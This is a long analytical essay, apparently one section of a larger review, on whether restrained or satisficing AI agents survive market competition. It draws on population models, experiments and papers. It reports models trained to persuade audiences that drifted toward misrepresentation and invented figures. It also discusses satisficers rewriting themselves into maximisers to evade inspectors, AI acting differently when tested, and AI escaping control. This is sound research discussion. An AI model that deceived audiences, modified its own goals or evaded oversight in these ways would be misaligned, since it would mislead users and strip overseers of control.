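Safe products therefore did well when the newspaper was accurate enough and neither reading it nor making products safe cost too much. But even then, the newspaper's success reduced demand for it. Similarly, Lewis-Sandy's community loses its source of comparison after the careful butler wins, but in that case the winner stays in place.

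### Trusting or checking

Users can also check products themselves. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models repeated dealings between a user and a developer, and defines trust as checking less often. Some users always adopt the product without checking, and some never adopt it. Others check every time and stop using the product after finding it unsafe. More trusting users check less often after a run of good results. If such a user begins to trust the product after three good results in a row, and then checks a quarter of the time, ten rounds with a safe product require fewer than five checks on average.

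Checking alone can't keep products safe. Suppose a developer earns 4 per round when a user adopts its product, safety costs 1, and there is no penalty for an unsafe product. Over ten rounds with a user who always checks, a safe developer averages 3 per round, while an unsafe one sells only in the first round and averages 0.4, so the safe developer earns more. But once all products are safe, users who stop checking save the cost of checking, and others copy them. When users never check, the unsafe developer earns 4 per round, more than the safe developer's 3.

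With a penalty of 1.5 for each unsafe adoption, the unsafe developer earns 2.5 from users who never check, so it no longer gains by exploiting their trust. The penalty has to be greater than the extra cost of safety, as Bashir and colleagues also conclude.

Penalties don't help if no one adopts any product, because an unsafe developer without customers pays no penalty and a safe one still pays for safety. Cautious users can start adopting if checking is affordable. Suppose half the developers are safe, and a user gains 4 per round from a safe product and loses 4 from an unsafe one. A user who adopts without checking breaks even on average. One who checks loses heavily only in the first round with an unsafe developer and averages 1.8 minus the cost of a check, so that user benefits from adopting if a check costs less than 1.8.

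Bashir and colleagues found three long-run outcomes: unsafe products that nobody uses, unsafe products that most people use, and safe products that most people use. The third outcome required a large enough penalty for unsafe products and checks easy enough for users to make at least occasionally. Their model assumes a fixed penalty, so it doesn't show whether a regulator would detect unsafe products or impose the penalty reliably.

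In both models, an unsafe product harms its user. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues explicitly exclude harm to the rest of society. If a newspaper reported that fast butlers lower the water pressure for the whole street, a household that cares only about its own tea would have no reason to act on the report.

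## Does it matter whom users copy and when they are content?

Many people never compare their agent with anyone else's, and look for another only when theirs disappoints them. If households choose butlers this way, a satisficing butler can keep a large share of the town. With the same two butlers and the same payoffs, it would lose nearly all its households if they copied one another instead.

### Users who leave only when dissatisfied

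Suppose every household has the same aspiration level A, and now and then considers whether its butler meets it. The household leaves its butler with probability

1 / (1 + exp(β(π − A))),

where π is the payoff from its own butler and β is the selection intensity. The curve has the same shape as the Fermi rule, but the household compares its payoff with A and needs to know nothing about the neighbours. If it gets exactly A, it leaves half the time. If it gets far more than A, it hardly ever leaves.

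Lim and Wittek (2018), in *Satisfied-defect, unsatisfied-cooperate*, analyse this rule for players who choose between cooperating and defecting. A dissatisfied player switches to the other option. If q_S and q_M are the probabilities that users of the satisficing and the maximising butler leave, the two flows balance when the satisficing butler's share is

x* = q_M / (q_M + q_S).

In one example, a satisficing butler gives a payoff of 0.9, a maximising one gives 1.0, and households have an aspiration level of 0.8. At β = 1, a household leaves a satisficing butler 47.5% of the time and a maximising one 45.0%, so the satisficing butler keeps 49% of the town. At β = 10, the probabilities of leaving are 27% and 12%, and the satisficing butler keeps 31%. If households copied one another by the Fermi rule instead, a satisficing butler that started with half of a large town would fall to 1% in 92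 rounds at β = 1 and in about ten at β = 10.

The difference comes from how a rare butler gains users. Under copying, a satisficing butler gains a household only when someone meets one of its users, so it gains fewer as it becomes rarer. Under the dissatisfaction rule, every household that gives up a maximising butler tries the satisficing one, no matter how few neighbours have it. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in structured populations* (2018) points out that such rules can bring back an option that has disappeared from the neighbourhood.

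The satisficing butler's long-run share depends on both the aspiration level and β.

| Aspiration level | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 10 | Share at β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 49% | 31% | below 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 49% | 38% | 0.7% |
| 1.0 | 49% | 41% | 33% |
| 1.2 | 49% | 48% | 50% |

The figure for an aspiration level of 0.8 and β = 100 is very bad for the satisficing butler, but the town would take an extremely long time to reach it. A household with a satisficing butler leaves it about once in 22,000 reviews, so with monthly reviews the butler would take more than a thousand years to lose half its users. If the aspiration level is 0.95, which only the maximising butler meets, almost all of the satisficing butler's users leave at the first review.

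When users judge their own payoffs accurately, a satisficing agent is safe for practical purposes as long as it gives them clearly more than they aspire to. It is in most danger when their aspirations lie between what it offers and what its rival offers. If neither agent meets their aspirations, users keep switching between the two, and each agent has about half of them at any time.

The same rule can also preserve agents that hold back for the sake of others. In Lim and Wittek's game, a cooperator gives up a payoff of ρ to help another player and always earns less than a defector, so copying would eliminate cooperators. Under the rule, when selection is weak, their share settles near 1/2 − βρ/8, which is 49% if ρ = 0.1 and β = 1.

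Lim and Wittek also propose a rule in which players defect when satisfied and cooperate when dissatisfied. Under this rule, cooperators are in the majority whenever the aspiration level exceeds (1 − ρ)/2. On a street with a shared pipe, disappointed households would turn to the slow butler. Lim and Wittek consider the rule psychologically intuitive but did not test it on people.

### Do people compare payoffs?

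Lim and Wittek justify their approach by citing experiments in which people did not compare payoffs when they changed strategy in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They add that people often can't see what others earn.

*Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) tested whether people act differently when they can see others' earnings. The experimenters had 144 people play 50 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in groups of 16, each person against four neighbours on a grid. Everyone saw what their neighbours had done, but only 80 people also saw what their neighbours had earned.

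Overall cooperation and earnings did not differ significantly between the two conditions, but participants' responses to earning less than their neighbours did. According to the statistical model that Grujić and Lenaerts fitted, participants who earned as much as their neighbours changed their action about 29% of the time. Those who were ten points behind changed it about 44% of the time if they could see their neighbours' earnings and 35% if they could not. Grujić and Lenaerts read this as imitation of more successful neighbours, though they acknowledge that people may simply have reacted emotionally to being behind.

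Imitation is easy to overestimate in such games. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) found that about 75% of players' actions matched what their most successful neighbour had done in the previous round. But that neighbour had almost always defected, so players who defected for other reasons also appeared to be imitating.

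These experiments concern how people choose to treat one another, and I know of none on how people switch between AI agents. The experiments suggest that users will compare payoffs to some extent if they can see them. Users see their own results every day, but they see other people's only through conversations, reviews and published rankings. Rankings would therefore make users behave more like copiers. This would help a restrained agent whose true payoff is higher, but one whose payoff is lower would lose some of the protection it gets from contented users.

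### When aspirations rise

A household that is happy with a payoff of 0.9 may become less happy after the neighbours describe a butler worth 1.0. In the extreme case, the household sets its aspiration level, A, to the payoff the last neighbour reported, π_peer, and switches to that neighbour's type of butler if it is dissatisfied. Replacing A with π_peer in the leaving rule gives exactly the Fermi rule, so all the results for copying apply.

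Envy leads to a similar result. *Context-based Imitation and the Evolution of Behavioral Rules* (2023) considers people who feel a loss when a peer in the same situation outperforms them, but no gain when they outperform the peer. Of the imitation rules it considers, copying the peer whenever the peer has done better minimises this loss.

*Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size* describes a less extreme version. Users' aspiration levels vary randomly and evenly between a lower limit a and an upper limit b, and these limits can move as the population changes. A dissatisfied user picks another user at random and adopts their type without asking how well it works. Provided that both payoffs lie between the limits, the satisficing share x follows

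dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_S − π_M)/(b − a).

This is the replicator equation again, so the lower-paying agent loses all its users although nobody ever compares two payoffs.

Suppose aspirations in the town range from 0.6 to 0.8 at first. Both types of butler satisfy every household, so nobody leaves. As households hear about better tea, the range rises to between 0.8 and 1.0. At each review, half the households with a satisficing butler are now dissatisfied, while all those with a maximising butler are still content, so the ratio of satisficing to maximising butlers falls by 39% a round. If aspirations rise further, to between 0.9 and 1.1, all the households with a satisficing butler are dissatisfied, and so are half of those with a maximising one. The ratio keeps falling at the same speed because the difference between the two dissatisfied shares is still one half.

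Rising aspirations do not have this effect if dissatisfied households try the other type of butler. In the table above, raising the aspiration level from 0.8 to 1.0 at β = 10 increases the satisficing butler's share from 31% to 41%, because households with maximising butlers become dissatisfied too. If every household aspires to the town's average payoff, the share settles at 38%.

Where dissatisfied users go can therefore matter more than how easily they become dissatisfied. Even if the aspiration level stays at 0.8, the satisficing butler dies out when households that leave their butler switch to a random neighbour's. Its users leave slightly more often, and it attracts new ones only in proportion to its current share. At β = 1 it declines half as fast as under the Fermi rule. A comparison website that listed all agents in random order would protect a minority agent much better than one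 that listed the most popular first.

### Neighbours and clusters

In a real town, households mostly see their neighbours' butlers. Suppose a hundred households stand around a ring road, and each compares its payoff only with those of the two next door. Fifty households in a row have satisficing butlers, which give them a payoff of 0.9, and the rest have maximising butlers, which give them 1.0.

Only households at the two ends of the satisficing block have a neighbour with a different butler, so the block can grow or shrink only at its ends. At β = 1 it loses 0.525 households a round on average and gains 0.475. It shrinks by about one household every 20 rounds and lasts nearly 1,000 rounds, or about 80 years with monthly reviews. But the odds of a loss against a gain are the same as in a town where everyone mixes, so the satisficing butler's chance of eventually taking over is still 0.0067.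 When the payoff gap is fixed, this kind of clustering delays the defeat of the lower-payoff agent without making it less likely.

Clusters can change the winner if payoffs depend on what the neighbours have. On the street with the shared pipe, a fast butler has an average advantage of 1 − 2/n over a slow one when streets of n households form at random. Now let r be the amount by which slow butlers' neighbours are more likely to have slow butlers than fast butlers' neighbours are. The fast butler's advantage becomes

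1 − 2/n − r · 2(n − 1)/n.

On streets of four, slow butlers do better on average once r exceeds one third. On streets of 64, r has to exceed 0.49.

This advantage helps the slow butler only if households compare themselves with people on other streets. Within any one street, a household with a fast butler always does $1 better than one with a slow butler. Households that copy the people next door will therefore adopt fast butlers and break up the clusters that made slow butlers worthwhile.

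In many simulations, cooperators survive in clusters when players copy successful neighbours, but experiments with people have mostly failed to reproduce this. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, repeated a classic simulation in which players on a 13 by 13 grid copied their best-performing neighbour. Cooperation either disappeared or spread to nearly everyone, depending on the starting point, and never settled at the level they observed among real players. Grujić and Lenaerts chose payoffs for which one theory predicted 45% to 60% cooperation, but cooperation fell from 50% to around 30% within about ten rounds, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators.

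The shape of the network seems to matter less when users judge their agent by their own aspirations. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* finds that predictions about which strategy succeeds hold across a large class of networks, possibly because individuals ignore their peers' payoffs.

A few prominent users may also influence many others. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task* reports on a 100-question quiz in which people could copy one another's answers. Most of the 225 participants copied rarely, and 68 never did. Yet in 16 of the 20 groups that had information about who was successful, others copied one person more than ten times. If most households in a town look to the same person for advice, the outcome depends heavily on which butler that person owns. Luck then matters more than you would expect from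 the number of households, and it can favour either design.

### When groups compete

*Expanding the understanding of majority-bias in children's social learning* explains that if people adopt the majority's behaviour more often than its share of the group would suggest, groups become more uniform internally and more distinct from each other. A street where most households have restrained butlers would then tend to keep them. If such streets do better as a whole, other streets may imitate them.

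*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models this process for two ways of using generative AI. People who use AI as a complement ask it for suggestions but do most of the work themselves. People who use it as a substitute let it produce most of the result. Neither use corresponds to a satisficing agent, but the model is relevant to agents that benefit the group while giving their own users less in the short run.

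In each generation, 1,000 people try to learn a skill from the most skilled person they can find. Most end up somewhat worse than this teacher, but a few do better and become the teachers of the next generation. AI reduces the typical shortfall, α, but it also makes people's results more alike, which reduces their spread, s. A person's average result relative to the teacher is −α + 0.577s. The best result among N people is, on average,

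−α + s(0.577 + log N).

The table applies these formulas to the values in one of the paper's examples, for populations in which everyone learns in the same way.

| Use of AI | α | s | Average result relative to teacher | Best of 1,000 relative to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | −0.71 | +2.74 |
| Complement | 0.8 | 0.475 | −0.53 | +2.76 |
| Substitute | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.36 | +1.37 |

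Individuals do best using AI as a substitute, but the group's best performer then improves only half as much per generation. Because everyone in a mixed population learns from the same teacher, substitute users are always 0.17 ahead of complement users on average. People copy each other's use of AI according to skill, following the Fermi rule. Complement use faces a fixed payoff gap and dies out, as the satisficing butler did in the baseline model. Zhong and colleagues find that only substitute use survives in a well-mixed population.

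The long-run disadvantage of substitution appears when each kind of use spreads in a separate population. Zhong and colleagues ran 100 simulations in which 10% of people started as complement users and another 100 in which 10% started as substitute users. The substitute populations had higher median skill at first, but the complement populations overtook them after 18 generations.

To let groups compete, Zhong and colleagues divided the 1,000 people into three groups. One started with no AI, one with 10% complement users and one with 10% substitute users. People learned their skills within their own group. When they considered changing how they used AI, they met someone from their own group with probability G and someone from the whole population otherwise.

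In a single run with G = 0.85, complement use spread through all three groups. Without group boundaries, substitute use took over. When Zhong and colleagues varied G and ran the model 100 times, complement use became dominant only when G was above about 0.9. With weaker boundaries, it sometimes rose for a while before substitute use displaced it.

The boundary has to be strong because a substitute user gains an advantage immediately, while a group of complement users needs many generations to gain one. The exact threshold deserves little weight because the paper gives different values for AI's effects in different passages, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the model lacks strong empirical validation.

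Users of commercial AI agents read many of the same reviews, so few of them are likely to make nine in ten of their comparisons within one group. A company that chooses one agent for all its staff comes closer to the model. If an agent that kept employees skilled made the whole company more successful, other companies might copy the choice even though each employee would have preferred an agent that did everything. But the benefit has to stay within the group, because a company gains no advantage over its competitors from an agent whose restraint benefits them all equally.

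### Staying with an agent that has stopped being better

Users who copy by the Fermi rule take payoffs into account. But people may also adopt whatever others use because they assume somebody has checked it. If nobody has, a whole town can stay with the worse agent.

Suppose updates occasionally change which of two butlers is better. The better one gives a household a payoff of 1.0 and the other 0.9. Some households test both and always pick the better one, but testing lowers their payoff by 0.02, to 0.98. The rest copy a random household's choice without testing. If y is the share of copiers who have the better butler, copiers get 0.9 + 0.1y on average.

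When most households test, nearly all copiers have the better butler and earn more than the testers, so households stop testing. With fewer testers, the town takes longer to react to each update, and more copiers are left with the wrong butler. The two groups do equally well when 80% of copiers have the better butler. Everyone then gets 0.98 on average, the same as if nobody could copy and everyone tested.

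This is Rogers' paradox, which Alan Rogers described in 1988. Easy copying removes the reason to collect the information that makes copying useful, so it may not benefit a population even though it seems like it should.

If testing becomes rare, the town recovers slowly from an update. Suppose everyone has the butler that used to be better. Of the households that reconsider in each round, 5% test and the others copy at random. Half the town has the better butler after about 14 rounds and 90% after about 46, but if nobody tests, every household keeps the worse one.

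*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) extends the paradox to people who learn from AI. It simulates 1,000 people in a world where the best behaviour has a 1% chance of changing at each step. People can learn the behaviour for themselves, which carries a penalty and may fail, or learn without a penalty from an AI system that reflects the population's average knowledge. The population did no better with the AI than without it, scoring about 0.58 on the paper's measure of how well people were adapted to the world. Making the penalty for learning alone larger relative to that for learning from the AI did not help either.

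People were less well adapted when developers updated the AI too rarely, especially if the world changed quickly. Blocking access to the AI whenever it was worse than individual learning reduced people's reliance on it but did not improve the population's score. The score rose when people checked the AI's answer and, if it was wrong, worked out the right one for themselves. Checking helped less when using the AI weakened people's ability to learn on their own.

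Collins and colleagues' model has only one AI system, so it doesn't directly show how users choose between agents. But a user who copies a neighbour's choice of agent likewise depends on somebody having tested it. Copying without checking favours whichever agent is already popular. It could protect a satisficing agent from a better maximising one, or keep people with a maximising agent after over-optimisation has made it worse.

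People do not always copy so carelessly. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) had 606 participants guess whether an urn contained mostly red or mostly green balls. In one condition, groups of eight saw every ball that any member had drawn. In another, they also saw one another's past guesses, which added no information about the urn. Participants who saw the guesses were right more often. They relied on the guesses almost only when similar numbers of red and green balls had been drawn, which made their own evidence weak.

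In *Learning Together, Better, Faster*, Barfuss, Tittel and Mann (2026) show that simulated learners can learn to copy when uncertain from rewards alone, so the habit may not require a special instinct. They also show that learning from another's choices raises the learners' rewards by up to 14%.

However, in both studies the right answer was the same for everyone. *Unpredictable benefits of social information can lead to the evolution of individual differences in social learning* models people who benefit from different things, and finds that copying can lead them to adopt things that harm them. For example, a household that needs an agent to reliably make one cup of tea may copy a neighbour who wants as much tea as possible, and end up with an agent that suits only the neighbour.

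Users who get legal or medical advice from an agent often have only weak evidence about how good the agent is. If they behave like Agranov and colleagues' participants, they will rely most on other people's choices in the areas where those people are also least able to check an agent's quality.

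## Would non-maximising agents stay that way under market pressure?

The population models so far let households switch butlers but keep each butler's design fixed. A real manufacturer that is losing households can redesign its butler, and a capable enough butler might one day redesign itself. A restrained product could then keep its users while gradually losing its restraint.

### A threshold that creeps upwards

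Suppose the best possible plan is worth 1.00 to a household, and a satisficing butler always delivers exactly its threshold, 0.90. The manufacturer lets households try this version and one with a threshold of 0.91, then asks which they want to keep. If they choose according to the Fermi rule's S-curve, with a selection intensity of 1, 50.25% pick the 0.91 version. About 160,000 answers would be enough to distinguish this from an even split, and a mass-market manufacturer could easily collect them. Ten such updates raise the threshold to 1.00, which only the best plan can meet. The butler then has to find the best plan, as a maximiser does, although nobody decided to build one.

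Extra optimisation might eventually make the tea worse. In that case, these tests would stop the threshold from rising too far only if households judged the butlers by the tea itself rather than by a flawed score.

Some kinds of restraint are more easily lost than others. The aspiration-based agent of Dima and colleagues has its target range written into its algorithm, so someone would have to change the range on purpose. A language model that holds back only because of its instructions and training can lose that restraint when it is trained further for a different aim.

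### Training to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. The researchers instructed them to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

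For each item, the model wrote two messages. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 audience members with different biographies, who commented on both messages and each chose one. In rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model to reproduce the message that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. In a second method, text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

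They tested each trained model against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per setting, and GPT-4o checked the messages for problems. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| Setting | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | Share of messages with each problem, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation 2.3% → 2.6% |
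| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Invented figures 5.7% → 7.2%; populism 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Invented figures 5.1% → 6.4%; populism 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figures 1.7% → 4.8%; unsafe encouragement 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Invented figures 7.8% → 5.5%; unsafe encouragement 1.0% → 1.4% |

In one case of misrepresentation, a pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. El and Zou count invented figures, meaning numbers that do not appear in the source, as disinformation. For example, one post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the figure in the source was "at least 78". They count populism as a problem because it can oversimplify issues and turn people against each other, though a campaign statement can use populist phrases without saying anything false.

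The paper's abstract oversimplifies the trade-off. For sales, it pairs a 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 6.3% gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The gain is also a win rate of 56.3% in head-to-head contests, compared with an even 50%, not a 6.3% increase in the number of products sold.

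Many of the rises involve only a few messages. Qwen's misleading sales pitches went from about 9 in 1,024 to 13, which could easily be chance. Qwen's social media posts with invented figures went from about 17 to 49, the only rise in the table that is clearly too large for chance on a rough calculation that treats messages as independent. The overall pattern is more convincing, since 18 of the 20 comparisons across both training methods show an increase.

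That pattern depends partly on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, the trained models generally won more contests than before, but problems increased in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%. Invented figures in the election task did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%.

El and Zou also tested one of the trained models on people. In 925 choices between two sales pitches, 38 participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as the simulated customers did. They calculated statistical significance as if the choices were independent, although each person made about 24 of them. Participants saw the pitches but not the product itself. El and Zou acknowledge that real users who know more could penalise invented claims, which might reduce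 the problem. They did not test the election or social media messages on people.

The experiment shows how a developer that rewards only success can weaken a restraint it has explicitly asked for. A supplier can resist some of this pressure. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks. The experiment does not compare satisficing agents with maximising ones, because the trained models write their messages without searching for the best one.

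Competition may not affect all models alike. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studies twelve language models that run simulated businesses and email one another. Competition reduced profits overall, most of all for the flagship models, but more capable models did not send misaligned messages more often. The study compares different models, so it doesn't show what training for profit would do to any one of them.

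According to *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), models can also drift when the feedback is harmless. One of its experiments continually updates a model on comments from simulated users who only offer praise or state innocent style preferences, and who accept refusals. If this is right, a developer can't prevent drift just by not rewarding deception.

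Competition can also help users. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) gives a condition under which every user gets the benefits of a fully aligned model even though every provider has its own aims. For a single user, the user's objective must equal some mixture of the providers' objectives with no negative weights. If one butler favours an expensive tea importer and a rival butler is equally biased against it, the average of their objectives is what the household wants. But if every seller gains from exaggerating, no such mixture removes the exaggeration. The result also covers only users, not other people affected, such as neighbours on the same water pipe.

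### Natural selection or domestication?

El and Zou's models changed over a single round of training. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition will shape AI systems in a similar way over many generations. He reasons that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI agents would probably be selfish.

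He supports the first claim with three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because companies build different systems, base new versions on old ones, and copy whatever sells.

"Selfish" here means that a system's behaviour helps it spread at others' expense, whether or not it has any intentions. The term is so broad that *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies it to AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors, because doing so reduces human control.

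Hendrycks argues that agents with weaker constraints will generally outperform those with stronger ones. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can occasionally profit from something the first must refuse.

Even a tiny advantage could matter if generations are short. If the extra options help a variant spread 0.1% faster per generation, it doubles its numbers relative to the stricter variant every 693 generations. That would take about 17,000 years with human generations of 25 years, but less than two years if companies released a new version every day.

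However, extra options can hurt an agent when others know about them. In Ao and Wu's model, conditional cooperators cooperate with someone whose AI cannot defect, but may refuse if the AI can. Hendrycks's comparison therefore works best when customers and regulators can't see an agent's constraints or don't care about them.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more offspring than others. Yet many breeds are docile, because breeders prevent aggressive dogs from reproducing. Selection produces selfish animals mainly when it is blind, meaning that nobody deliberately chooses which animals reproduce. AI companies choose which systems to develop and release, so Boudry and Friederich consider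 domestication the better comparison.

They don't claim that domesticated systems are safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would probably become dangerously selfish if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources over many generations.

The disagreement therefore depends on who controls the copying, what they can observe, and whether competition leaves them free to act on what they observe. Hendrycks expects people to hand over more and more decisions, eventually even the design of new AI systems, because companies that refuse will fall behind. Boudry and Friederich reply that even AI systems that escaped human control might plan their successors deliberately. Selection would still not be blind, though it might no longer serve people.

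Moloch's Bargain is a useful test of the domestication argument. El and Zou controlled every step of the copying, and simulated customers chose which messages the models learned from. Misleading pitches still became slightly more common, because customers rewarded pitches that appealed to them and had no way to check the facts. So human control over copying is not enough if the people choosing can't observe the trait that matters. Users' liking for flattery creates the same problem. But nothing in the experiment resembled a drive for self-preservation or dominance, the traits that Boudry and Friederich mainly doubt markets will produce.

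Boudry and Friederich's main evidence on competition comes from older technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about crashes, investigators publish their causes, and regulators set standards. Nuclear power has also become safer. They concede that AI has many more uses than a reactor and so more ways to go wrong, and that its designers understand it less well, but they note that breeders shaped animals without understanding genetics. However, an AI system could behave well during tests and badly afterwards, which a dog can't easily do. They answer that a system would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness, so deception doesn't explain how selfishness first evolves.

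If they are right, a restrained agent can survive as long as the people who choose between versions want restraint and can recognise it. Those people need not be the agent's users. For example, an insurer or regulator could reject any update that raised the threshold.

### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

An agent that can rewrite its own code might abandon restraint without any help from its manufacturer. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers a satisficer that is content once its expected utility reaches a target. If each paperclip is worth one unit of utility and the target is 9, for example, it can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. Armstrong argues that, in general,

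E(U, if an agent maximises U) ≥ E(U, if an agent satisfices U),

because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. A maximiser can therefore reach any target that an otherwise identical satisficer can reach. If finding a good plan is difficult and rewriting itself is easy, becoming a maximiser may be the simplest way for the satisficer to meet its target.

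The inequality shows that a satisficer has no reason to refuse this change, but not that it wants to change. If its current methods already meet the target, not changing is also acceptable, so the outcome depends on which option it considers first.

A reader of Armstrong's post described a case where the satisficer does need to change into a maximiser. A game show contestant has a target of 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she turns down the 9. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects 8.5 on average. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10 and expect 9, which meets her target. She could also meet it by committing in advance to refuse the 9, which is exactly what a maximiser would do in this game. With a target of 8.5, she would not need to do either.

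Armstrong allows an exception for cases in which other agents penalise maximisers. Suppose a satisficing butler has an expected utility of 0.9 and a target of 0.85. Becoming a maximiser would raise its expected utility to 1.0 if it weren't caught, but inspectors catch maximisers with probability p and shut them down, leaving a utility of 0. Its expected utility after the change is therefore 1 − p, which misses the target if p is above 15%. If p is between 10% and 15%, the change would make the butler worse off, but it would have no reason to refuse because it would still meet its target. Deterring a satisficer therefore takes a larger expected penalty than deterring an agent that wants as much utility as possible. Inspectors must also be able to examine how the butler makes decisions, which its users usually can't do.

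Another solution is to give the target an upper limit as well as a lower one. *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), also by Armstrong, describes agents that keep their expected utility within a range. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, a range of 0.8 to 0.9 means the butler must succeed between 80% and 90% of the time. A maximiser that succeeds 99% of the time would be above the range, so the butler has a reason not to become one.

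The goal has to cap the probability of success as well as the amount of tea to prevent extremes such as the guard on the kettle. Aspiration-based agents can have such a cap, since the simplest goal in *aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs* is to make a variable's expected value equal a target.

The cap does not guarantee mild behaviour. As Armstrong acknowledges, the butler could act like a maximiser 85% of the time and do nothing otherwise. Limiting the variance of the outcome can help in other cases, but not here. If the only outcomes are success and failure, an 85% chance of success has the same variance whether it comes from modest effort or from choosing randomly between extreme effort and none. The butler could also keep its estimate in the range by avoiding information, for example by not reading the thermometer.

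Such an agent may not remain stable either. In one of Armstrong's examples, three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and one is removed at random before the agent chooses. The agent has to keep its expected utility between 4 and 6. If it must decide in advance which action to take from each pair, and can't randomise, it can succeed by choosing 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, which averages 5. Any consistent ranking gives an average below 4 or above 6, so the agent needs circular preferences, like those of the fruit trader's victim. Armstrong expects agents of this kind to rewrite themselves quickly, though not into maximisers.

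Capping a butler's chance of success can also lose it users. If a household's payoff equals its butler's chance of success, a butler that succeeds 85% of the time gives a payoff 0.14 lower than one that succeeds 99% of the time. In a town of a hundred households that copy one another with a selection intensity of 1, starting from an equal split, the chance that every household ends up with the 85% butler is about one in 1,100. Raising that butler's success rate to 97.5% increases the chance to 32%, but also gives the butler more reason to take extreme measures to make success more certain.

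### When restraint competes with expansion

In July 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a talk, *Can goodness compete?*, about whether good values would survive competition in the very long run. He assumes that AI systems do the work and reliably pursue the values people give them. He discusses what agents value, not how they make decisions, so the good agents in his examples may well be maximisers.

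In a negative-sum contest, such as an arms race or the street with the shared pipe, everyone ends up worse off than they could have been. Since everyone would prefer another outcome, they can agree to stop if their commitments are credible. Carlsmith is optimistic that agreements can prevent many such contests, partly because better technology may make commitments easier to enforce.

The other problem arises when some values are better suited to competition than others. The "strategy-stealing assumption", which Carlsmith credits to Paul Christiano, is that good agents can avoid this disadvantage by copying their rivals' methods. For example, a utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser could gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they eventually used them.

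This fails against agents that Carlsmith compares to locusts, which value growth and consumption for their own sake. They might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else would not copy them, and an agreement wouldn't help because the locusts don't see the waste as a loss. Good agents could also be at a disadvantage because they refuse to lie or steal, have vulnerable people to protect, or take time to reflect.

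A satisficing agent also stops gathering resources once it has enough, so it could copy an expansionist rival's methods only up to that point. If the two started with equal resources and the rival's grew by 1% a year while the satisficer's stayed the same, the satisficer's share of the total would fall from half to 1% in about 460 years, even if it lost nothing.

Carlsmith proposes constraining unequal competition, for example by forbidding people to create locust-like agents or by stopping such agents before they become powerful. He thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of this. But he warns that it could lead to tyranny or stagnation, and he is unsure whether it is possible, because it would take great foresight and control. If only a narrow set of values is dangerous, the limits could be narrower too, and everyone else could continue to compete.

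Restrained agents would need less protection if they could easily defend what they hold. In an online reply to the talk, a commenter gave perhaps an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, and concluded that unrestricted competition with locusts might lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith doubts that anyone can be so confident about warfare in space. In a market, an agent can't defend its users in the same way, because they are free to leave. The closest equivalent to a well-defended holding is a user who is content with their agent and doesn't compare it with other people's.
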